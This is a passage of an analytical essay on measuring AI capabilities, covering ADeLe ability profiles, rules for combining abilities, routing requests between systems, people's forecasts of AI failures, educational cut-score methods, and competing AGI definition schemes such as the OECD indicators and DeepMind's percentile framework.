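In the tests, however, r = 0.25 did best of the three settings, with an AUROC of 0.76. The ordinary average and the geometric mean both scored 0.74. The geometric mean takes the same root of every product, so it ranks items in the same order as the product and has the same AUROC. The strict rule that a task needs every ability, which the product expresses, therefore did slightly worse than the more lenient r = 0.25.

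This result doesn't prove that AI systems can make up for a missing ability, because errors in the ratings would produce it too. If GPT-4o rates one of an item's 18 demands two levels too high, a rule that depends heavily on the largest shortfall will base its forecast mostly on that error, while a more lenient rule will average most of it away.

The formula's AUROC of 0.76 is only a little higher than the 0.73 that a single difficulty rating achieved on seen tasks. The comparison is rough because the formula was not trained, while the assessor for the single rating learned from the system's answers. Zhou and colleagues also tested the formula on the same battery they used to estimate the abilities. This gives the formula little unfair advantage, because they estimated only 18 abilities from more than 16,000 items, but it does not show how the formula would do on new benchmarks.

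The formula's percentages are less reliable than its ordering. The calibration error was 0.11 with r = 0.25 and 0.21 with the geometric mean, compared with 0.01 for the random forest on seen tasks. One cause may be that the formula treats the chance of a lucky guess as one more ability, whereas the three-parameter model treats it as a minimum for the forecast. A question that nobody can guess therefore lowers the forecast even for a system that has no need to guess. If a system has a chance of 0.95 on all 18 scales, the geometric mean gives 0.89 for a question with four options and 0.75 for an open question with a 1% chance of a lucky guess. Taken literally, the formula gives a forecast of zero when the guessing chance is exactly zero.

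A tester with some of the system's answers could correct the percentages by fitting a curve that maps the formula's output to observed success rates. This would not change the AUROC, because the items would stay in the same order.

### Newer systems and workplace tasks

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, applied a version of the method to newer systems, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5-nano. They wrote their own rubrics for 18 abilities that most jobs draw on, such as working memory, planning and understanding other people, and had GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rate almost 20,000 benchmark items. They dropped two abilities because the two models' ratings differed too much, then merged the other 16 into eight groups because items that demanded one ability in a group usually demanded the others too.

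Their rule for combining abilities differs from the formula above in two ways. It ignores any ability that the item doesn't need, and it gives extra weight to the largest shortfall:

log-odds of success = constant − ln(average of exp(−margin))

The margin is ability minus demand, with ability on a logarithmic scale. In the toy case, the task makes no demand on the system's first and fourth abilities, so only the margins of −2 and 3 count. With a constant of 0, the forecast is 0.21, which is much closer to the strict rule's result than to any of the means.

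Prunty and colleagues checked the method on 20 simulated agents with known abilities. They generated the agents' answers from the rule, then estimated the abilities from those answers. The correlation between true and estimated abilities averaged 0.84 over the eight dimensions and was never lower than 0.76. But they used the same rule to generate the answers and to estimate the abilities, so the check cannot show that real systems follow it. They acknowledge this and leave that test to future work.

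The simulations also showed that, under this rule, one system's answers cannot determine the overall level of its abilities, because raising all of them by 1 and lowering the constant by 1 changes no forecast. When each agent had its own constant, the estimates recovered the shape of the profiles well, but the correlation between true and estimated overall levels was only 0.12. With one constant for all the agents, it rose to 0.98. Prunty and colleagues therefore fitted their six real systems together, so adding a seventh could change the estimates for the others. ADeLe's separate curves avoid that dependence.

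The six systems had similar profiles. Five were strongest in semantic memory, which is knowledge of facts and concepts, and all six were weak in reasoning about objects. Gemini 3.1 Pro stood out in planning actions, with an estimate of 4.25. The next best was Gemini 3 Flash, at 2.37.

Prunty and colleagues surveyed employees about what their work requires and kept 410 responses. Each person picked the five most important activities in their job, chose five abilities for each activity, and divided 100 points among those abilities. The points measure how much each ability matters to an activity rather than the level of ability it demands, because employees cannot easily rate the demand level of every task they do. The suitability score for a system and an activity is the geometric mean of the system's abilities, weighted by these points.

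For example, an activity might depend only on planning and integrating information. For integrating information, Gemini 3 Flash has an estimate of 5.06 and Gemini 3.1 Pro has 4.90. Gemini 3.1 Pro gets the higher score for the activity whenever planning has more than about 8% of the weight. Below that, Gemini 3 Flash is ahead, but by less than the uncertainty in the estimates.

The score ranks candidates but does not predict success. A system could score high and still fail the activity every time, if the activity requires more than any current system has. Prunty and colleagues present the scores as a way to choose what to pilot. The survey also found that the same core abilities, including planning, semantic memory, working memory and language, are weighted most heavily for nearly all activities. When activities have similar requirements and systems have similar profiles, most suitability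 scores will rank the systems in about the same order as a single index would.

### Success that depends on more than ability

A system can have every ability a task needs and still fail because of a habit, such as guessing when it should admit that it doesn't know. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) calls such habits propensities and tests whether measuring them improves forecasts.

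Ability curves always rise, because more ability never hurts, but too much or too little of a tendency can cause failure. Suppose the choice is between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so the right choice is the 50% chance. A very cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one goes for the $500. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore multiply two S-shaped curves, one rising and one falling:

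P = A × 1 / (1 + exp(−(tendency − lower limit))) × 1 / (1 + exp(−(upper limit − tendency)))

The factor A makes the chance reach 100% in the middle of the band. A further adjustment makes the curves steeper for narrow bands, which keeps the chance near 50% at each limit. If the upper limit is infinite, the falling curve has no effect and the formula becomes the usual one for abilities.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained random forests to predict success from the 18 ADeLe demands, with and without ratings for tendencies. GPT-4.1 produced these ratings by judging the limits for each item. The study used 12 models and six benchmarks from the ADeLe battery, none designed to test a tendency. Adding the tendency ratings raised the AUROC by 0.0015 on seen benchmarks, which could easily be chance, and by 0.019 on held-out ones, where predictions improved for 10 of the 12 models.

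The second gain is statistically significant (p = 0.007) and more than a third as large as the lead that the 19 scores had over a single difficulty rating on new benchmarks. But the significance test treats the 12 models as separate cases, and all of them faced the same six benchmarks, so it gives good evidence that the gain holds across models and much weaker evidence that it would hold on another benchmark.

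A second experiment tested the demands within a narrow set of tasks, using 360 questions with accompanying texts. For half of the questions, the text did not contain the answer, and the correct response was to say so. The ability demands alone gave average AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.69, although the questions all came from familiar sources. The small number of items and the instructions, which made some models overconfident or overly cautious, may explain part of the drop from 0.84. The similarity of the questions probably explains another part, since the assessor could no longer raise its AUROC by telling easy benchmarks from hard ones.

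### Choosing a system for each request

Zhou and colleagues say their assessors could be used to route each request to the system with the best balance of cost and success, and to refuse requests that are likely to fail. They cite an earlier assessor, a small language model that predicted a larger model's results without access to it and identified nearly half of the larger model's failures before it ran.

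Suppose a cheap system costs 1 cent per request, a strong one costs 20 cents, and a wrong answer costs the company 50 cents. The strong system is worth the extra 19 cents when its chance of success is higher by more than 19/50, or 38 percentage points. In the Rasch model, if the two systems have abilities of 1 and 3, their chances are 95% and 99% on an item of difficulty −2, 27% and 73% on one of difficulty 2, and 1% and 5% on one of difficulty 6. Only the middle item should go to the strong system, because the cheap one will probably get the easy item right and both will probably fail the hard one.

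A single scale is therefore enough for routing by difficulty, as long as there is a way to estimate how difficult each new request is. It can't help divide requests between two systems with equal overall ability, such as Llama 3.1 405B and the distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, because it would always choose the cheaper one. Only their profiles give a reason to split requests between them.

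The routing rule compares the difference between two systems' forecasts with a fixed threshold, so the forecasts need to be accurate as well as in the right order. On held-out benchmarks, the calibration error for GPT-4o was 0.06 with the 19 scores and 0.14 with the single difficulty rating. If the forecasts for two systems were off by 0.14 in opposite directions, the difference between them could shift by 0.28, enough to send many requests to the wrong system.

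A company can reduce this risk by adding results from its own tasks to the assessor's training data. It would run each candidate system on a sample of real requests, mark the answers, and have a language model rate what the requests demand. Retraining the assessor takes seconds, so nearly all the work is in collecting and marking the answers.

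## What is lost when a profile replaces a level, and can the two be combined?

A routing program can compare 18 ability estimates instantly, but a minister, a buyer or a newspaper reader usually wants a shorter answer, such as a named level. Any two systems either share a level or one ranks higher, and a rule or contract can use a level as a threshold.

Some contracts already rely on such a threshold. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes the agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI updated in October 2025. Microsoft keeps special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI says it has reached AGI, and a panel of experts must then verify the claim. This clause requires a yes-or-no answer, which a list of 18 numbers doesn't give, and neither does the word "AGI" until the panel agrees on a test.

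Short answers also spread more easily. Morris, the lead author of the 2023 levels, says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that people appreciate having a practical, empirical definition. The ADeLe Team thinks METR's time horizon became so influential mostly because it is easy to understand. Even ADeLe's own results were shortened for the public. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) opened with the news that AI can reason, "but only to a point", without specifying that point.

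A single label would lose little if all abilities improved together. Toner, an AI policy researcher, recalls that differences between definitions of AGI once seemed unlikely to matter, because AI might have progressed smoothly from the level of a preschooler to that of a high schooler and then a PhD graduate. Progress has been uneven, so the choice of definition now matters.

### When two profiles cross

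Suppose system A has an ability of 5 in reasoning and 3 in knowledge, and system B has 3 in reasoning and 4 in knowledge. With equal weights, A averages 4 and B averages 3.5. If reasoning gets only a quarter of the weight, A averages 3.5 and B averages 3.75. The averages are equal when reasoning gets a third of the weight. The right weight depends on the work someone wants done, not on the systems themselves.

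Choosing weights doesn't settle the order either, because the order also depends on the rule for combining the abilities. The table compares A with system C, which has 3.8 in both abilities. The harmonic mean, which for A is 2 divided by the sum of 1/5 and 1/3, penalises imbalance more than the geometric mean does.

| Rule, with equal weights | A (5 and 3) | C (3.8 and 3.8) | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
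| Ordinary average | 4.00 | 3.80 | A |
| Geometric mean | 3.87 | 3.80 | A |
| Harmonic mean | 3.75 | 3.80 | C |
| Lowest ability | 3.00 | 3.80 | C |

The harmonic mean also depends on where the scale puts its zero. If moving the zero raises every ability by 2, the harmonic means become 5.83 for A and 5.80 for C, and A takes the lead. Such a shift doesn't change how the profiles rank by ordinary average or by lowest ability. Using a mean that penalises imbalance therefore assumes a true zero, which is the least supported part of Zhou and colleagues' claim to have a ratio scale.

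The more scales a profile has, the more likely it is that each of two systems will lead on at least one. If one system had a 95% chance of leading on each of 18 independent scales, it would lead on all of them only 40% of the time. Real abilities tend to rise together, so clear orders are more common than this, especially between generations of models. GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten components of *A Definition of AGI*, so its weighted total is at least as high under any non-negative weights. Models from the same period, such as Llama 3.1 405B and the small distilled Qwen model, are harder to rank.

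### How well do people foresee AI failures?

Replacing a level with a profile is worthwhile for human readers only if it improves their predictions of where AI will succeed. People already make such predictions, mostly by generalising from a few answers they have seen. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies these generalisations through a survey. Respondents estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 examples across 79 tasks.

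For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, a trained program could partly predict the changes from the text of the questions. Vafa and colleagues used such a program to work out which questions people would trust each model with. Larger models did better on those questions when mistakes mattered little, but when mistakes mattered a lot, the largest models could do worse than smaller ones, because people drew overconfident conclusions from a few good answers.

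Vafa and colleagues illustrate the problem with two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. The same user may conclude that the second model is good at all mathematics and give it all three kinds of question. The second model, though more capable, then gets 67% right if there are equal numbers of each kind.

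This evidence is indirect. The survey asked about unnamed, hypothetical models, and the comparison between real models came from a program imitating people's reasoning, so nobody observed users choosing tasks. A profile also wouldn't help with the calculus example, because an ability scale assumes that a system that succeeds at tasks with high demands will mostly succeed at those with lower ones, and this model doesn't. Profiles can correct people's expectations only where failures follow the rated demands.

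In the game *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023), players see 28 questions and estimate the probability that GPT-4 answered each one correctly. The score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the player gave to what happened, so lower is better. A player who answers 50% every time scores 0.69.

The average score that Carlini lists for other players is worse than 0.69 on 26 of the 28 questions. The exceptions are naming the capital of France and a calculus problem. The average over all 28 questions is about 1.4, which a player would get by giving the true outcome a 25% chance every time.

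That average exaggerates how badly typical players did, since the score heavily penalizes confident errors. If nine players give the true outcome a 70% chance and one gives it 0.1%, the average score is 1.01, even though nine of the ten did better than a coin toss. The players also chose to take part, and the site asks visitors to send in questions that reveal surprising strengths or weaknesses, so its own questions may be unusually hard to forecast. Carlini warns that the game concerns GPT-4 at launch and that current models probably behave very differently. Still, the game shows that many people made confident forecasts that were wrong.

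Asking a system to predict its own success is only a partial remedy. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), every model was overconfident, though most could tell their successes from their failures better than chance. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this, apart from a trend among Claude models. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through long tasks.

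Accurate expectations of an AI system do seem to help its users. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) cites a study in which players who judged an AI partner's abilities more accurately won more often, and another in which people who improved their understanding of a recommendation system were more likely to get it to work to their satisfaction. But neither study gave participants an ability profile.

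No published experiment appears to have compared the forecasts of readers given a level with those of readers given a profile. The evidence that profiles predict success comes from trained assessors and formulas, which do arithmetic that a person looking at a chart does not. For example, a reader who averaged the four abilities in Zhou and colleagues' toy case would expect the system to pass the task it fails.

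### How educational tests turn a scale into levels

Schools have long needed both a fine-grained scale and short labels, and PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, reports both. Its mathematics scale started with an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100 across the OECD's mostly wealthy member countries, and is divided into bands about 62 points wide. Level 2 runs from about 420 to 482. Experts use the questions in each band to describe what pupils at that level can typically do. A pupil at 421 and one at 481 are both at Level 2, but their separate scores show the 60-point difference.

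PISA places a question at the ability where a pupil has a 62% chance of solving it, rather than 50%. In the Rasch model, a 62% chance means that the pupil's ability exceeds the question's difficulty by about 0.5, and each band is about 0.8 wide in the same units. A pupil at the bottom of a band therefore has a 62% chance on its easiest question and a 43% chance on its hardest, where the margin is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. So a pupil who has only just reached a level should solve about half of that level's questions, which makes the labels easy to interpret.

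The points that separate levels are called cut scores. PISA spaces them evenly, but many professional and school examinations ask a panel of experts to set them. In the Angoff method, each panelist imagines a candidate who only just deserves to pass and estimates their chance of answering each item correctly. The cut score is the sum of these chances, averaged over the panel. If the panel's average estimates for three items are 90%, 60% and 30%, the cut score is 1.8 correct answers. If the items have Rasch difficulties of 0, 2 and 4, a candidate with an ability of about 2.7 has an expected score of 1.8.

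In the bookmark method, panelists receive the items in order of difficulty and mark the last one that the borderline candidate would have a given chance of solving, such as two in three. If they mark the item with difficulty 2, the cut score is the ability that gives a two-in-three chance of solving it, which is 2 + ln 2, or 2.7 again. Requiring an 80% chance on the same item would raise the cut score to 3.4.

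The required chance of success matters just as much for AI systems. Take a system with an ability of 4.3 under Zhou and colleagues' definition, which uses a 50% chance. The level it reaches at a higher success rate is

level = ability − ln(chance / (1 − chance)) / slope

The table rounds each result down to a whole level, as a label would.

| Required chance of success | Slope 1 | Label | Slope 2 | Label |
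|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | Level 4 | 4.3 | Level 4 |
| 62% | 3.8 | Level 3 | 4.1 | Level 4 |
| 80% | 2.9 | Level 2 | 3.6 | Level 3 |

With a slope of 1, the same system is at level 4, 3 or 2 depending on the chance of success required, a convention that the label doesn't show. International surveys of adult literacy in the 1990s required an 80% chance, while the OECD's later survey of adult skills requires 67%. On a scale with a slope of 1, that change alone would raise everyone's level by about 0.7.

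The choice of success rate can even reverse the order of two systems on a single scale. Suppose one system has an ability of 4.3 and a slope of 1, while another has an ability of 4.0 and a slope of 3. The first is ahead at a 50% chance of success, but at 80% it manages demands only up to 2.9, while the second manages demands up to 3.5. A buyer who needs 80% reliability should therefore prefer the second system, even though its published ability is lower.

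Cutting a scale into levels also hides large differences within a level and exaggerates small ones across a cut score. With a slope of 1, systems with abilities of 4.0 and 4.9 have a 50% and a 71% chance on a level-4 item, yet both are at level 4. A system with an ability of 3.9 has a 48% chance and gets a lower label. Measurement error makes this worse near a cut score. If the estimate is 3.9 with a standard error of 0.3, there is roughly a 37% chance that the true ability is above 4. PISA avoids most of these problems by publishing the scores along with the levels.

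### Three schemes for AI

Three recent schemes combine several abilities with simpler labels or numbers: the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, *A Definition of AGI*, and the cognitive framework by Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind.

| Scheme | What it reports | How a system gets its place | Route to a single verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD indicators | one of five levels on each of several scales | expert judgment | none |
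| *A Definition of AGI* | ten component scores | tasks adapted from tests of people | sum of ten equal parts |
| Burnell and colleagues | a human percentile on each of ten faculties | the same tests for the system and a sample of people | the same percentile or better on all ten |

### Expert levels: the OECD indicators

The OECD's indicators, published in June 2025, rate abilities such as language, vision and physical manipulation on five-level scales. The format resembles PISA's, but experts assign the levels directly instead of calculating them from test answers. This lets the OECD rate abilities for which no common test exists, including robots' abilities, which ADeLe's text battery cannot measure. A rule can also refer to a level on one scale, such as vision, without referring to the others.

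The ADeLe Team objects that the OECD's levels don't come from experimental results. Without a link between levels and success rates, nobody can estimate how likely a level-3 system is to complete a particular task, or check whether two panels would place it at the same level. The team prefers to rate tasks and then use real results to determine which abilities matter. It concedes that the OECD's approach is simpler and can complement ADeLe, especially for policymakers.

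The team adds that the initial choice of abilities matters little as long as somebody builds predictive models on it. Zhou and colleagues' own tests suggest otherwise, since predictions based on the two rival lists they tried were far less accurate than those based on ADeLe's. The OECD's list might do well in such a test, which is a reason to run one, but the test would need ratings of tasks, which the indicators lack.

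### A percentage: *A Definition of AGI*

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores an AI on ten components from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll taxonomy of human abilities, each worth 10%, and a total of 100% means AGI. The paper describes tasks for testing each component. Anyone can grade an AI on these tasks by hand, using the best tests available at the time, so different graders may reach different totals.

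| Component | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The scheme gives a single number and a fixed goal, and the profile behind the number is easy to read. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits it with fixing the list of abilities before anyone tests a system, so that a developer can't pass by choosing a favourable subset. But that credit applies to the psychological theory. People writing about AI later adapted the tests to machines and added the weights.

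*A Definition of AGI* acknowledges that dividing its total score into ten equal parts is a choice. Its example is a system that scores 90% overall but 0% on long-term memory storage, and so could not retain anything new. It therefore recommends publishing the profile as well as the total. It also warns that strengths can disguise weaknesses. A model that can read a very long text at once may seem to have a long-term memory, and a model with a search engine may seem to recall facts reliably.

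Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, argues that equal weights treat a missing memory as no worse than a lack of speed, although a slow system can still learn. His alternative gives more weight to abilities that are central to general intelligence in people, such as 14% for reasoning and 6% for speed. He offers the weights only as an illustration, but they oddly lower the weight of long-term memory storage to 7%, so GPT-5's total rises from 57% to about 64% and GPT-4's from 27% to about 30%. New weights don't solve his problem, because any weighted average lets strong abilities compensate for a missing one.

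*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) instead changes the rule for combining scores. The first version of the definition gave GPT-5 a total of 58%, which is the ordinary average of its component scores. The geometric mean of the same scores is 16% and the harmonic mean is 0%. Fourati proposes averaging the results over a range of rules from the ordinary average to the harmonic mean, which gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%.

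The lower figures depend on conventions as much as the 58 does. GPT-5 scores 0% on long-term memory storage, so the true geometric mean is zero. Fourati gets 16 by replacing the zero with one millionth. Replacing it with 1% would give about 39. Raising the storage score to 30% would add only 3 points to the ordinary average but would lift the geometric mean from 16 to about 55.

Fourati also notes that 24% and 7% are close to the models' scores on two hard reasoning benchmarks. That is weak support, since a benchmark's designers could move its scores closer to any figure by making it easier or harder.

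Reynolds also objects to testing a system only once. A model might score 70% on reasoning problems today and 30% tomorrow, after losing the context it was relying on. Among other remedies, he proposes retesting the system under changed conditions and correlating the old and new profiles. The correlation reflects only the profile's shape, so a system would still count as perfectly stable if all its scores halved. He proposes separate measures for whether a system retains what it learns and whether it corrects its mistakes.

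Zhou and colleagues, who developed demand scales, argue that the percentage of tasks a model passes measures its ability only when it is tied to the tasks' demands or difficulties. A score of 7 out of 10 for reasoning doesn't show whether GPT-5 fails on hard problems or on easy ones of a particular type, so it gives no basis for predicting whether the model will solve the next problem. Their objection applies to the ten component scores as much as to the 57% total.

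A LessWrong post, *A bad definition of AGI*, raises a different objection. It describes a model that made a requested change and, when asked afterwards, said the change had been a bad idea. The post takes this as a sign that models lack something most people have, which no current definition captures. If so, adding abilities to the list or weighting them better would not help until someone could describe what is missing. Part of the behaviour may be a tendency to comply, which ability scores exclude by design.

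### Percentiles: DeepMind's framework

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues published their framework, which has eight basic faculties (perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions) and two that combine the others, problem solving and social cognition. Metacognition means monitoring one's own thinking, and executive functions include planning and resisting impulses. Testers would give a system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that no system has seen them in training, and an independent party should check them.

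A large sample of people would then do the same tasks under the same conditions, with access to the same tools. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system's entry for each faculty is the percentage of these people it outperforms. These adults are less skilled at most specialist tasks than the comparison group for the 2023 levels, so a system could more easily reach the same percentile in, for example, chemistry.

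The framework does not weight the ten faculties or add up their scores. It gives a simpler overall judgment by applying the same standard to each one. A system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many real situations, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample on every faculty. Burnell and colleagues chose the 99th percentile rather than the top score because the uncertainty around the best person's score is hard to quantify.

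Requiring a system to be above the median on every faculty is much stricter than it sounds. If scores on ten faculties follow a bell curve and any two faculties have a correlation of 0.5, only one person in 11 is above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, it would be one in 1,024. So a system could fail this requirement and still be more consistent than most people. The rule also provides no way to rank systems that fall short on different faculties.

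*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point, because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and nobody has fixed a standard set of tasks. Burnell and colleagues address the differences between people by specifying their sample and conditions, but the choice of tasks is still open, and a different set could change every percentile. *The Relativity of AGI* also calls human-level intelligence a sociological comparison rather than a criterion for a definition. A regulator might accept that, since a regulatory threshold needs an agreed reference group more than a formal theory.

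The framework is still a plan. The paper's profiles are of hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues say that existing tests leave large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In their announcement, they launched a public competition to build the missing tests. They see good theoretical reasons to expect weaknesses in each faculty to affect real tasks, but say that researchers still need to show how.

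The ADeLe Team considers the proposal by Burnell and colleagues better grounded than *A Definition of AGI* but objects that it lacks general scales and so can't predict well. The gap may be smaller than this suggests, because Burnell and colleagues mention item response theory as one way to score the faculties. If testers estimated item difficulties from the human sample, the scale wouldn't change whenever a new AI model appeared, but they would still need ratings of demands to forecast performance on new items.

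### A level for one purpose

A profile and a label are easiest to combine when the label refers to a particular use. Suppose a clinic wants an AI system to answer patients' messages. It decides that the work demands level 4 in applied sciences, which include medicine, and level 3 in mind modelling, and that the system must have an 80% chance of success at those levels. A candidate has abilities of 5.6 and 4.1, measured at the usual 50% chance of success, with a slope of 1. At 80%, its abilities are 4.2 and 2.7, so it fails on mind modelling. If the clinic required only a 62% chance, the abilities would be 5.1 and 3.6, and the system would pass.

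The result is a yes or a no, which a contract needs, and readers can see from the numbers why a system passed or failed. The clinic chose the two demands and the required chance of success, and it can publish them so that others can dispute them. If it later finds that the work is more demanding than it thought, it can raise the cut scores and reapply them to every candidate without retesting. Because each ability has its own minimum, the clinic also doesn't have to decide how much weight to give each one.

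With a profile, each use needs its own label, so there is no general label such as "Expert" to put in a headline. Strict minimums can also reject suitable systems, for example when a strong ability could make up for a weak one or when a demand rating is too high. A clinic may accept some wrong rejections because a wrong answer could hurt a patient, while a company sorting its own email might not.

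Passing the minimums also isn't enough to justify using the system. Each minimum covers one ability, and in this example an 80% chance of meeting each would leave a 64% chance of meeting both if the two were independent. Burnell and colleagues insist that anyone deploying a system must also test it on the actual work, and they see ability tests as a way to explain the failures found in that testing.
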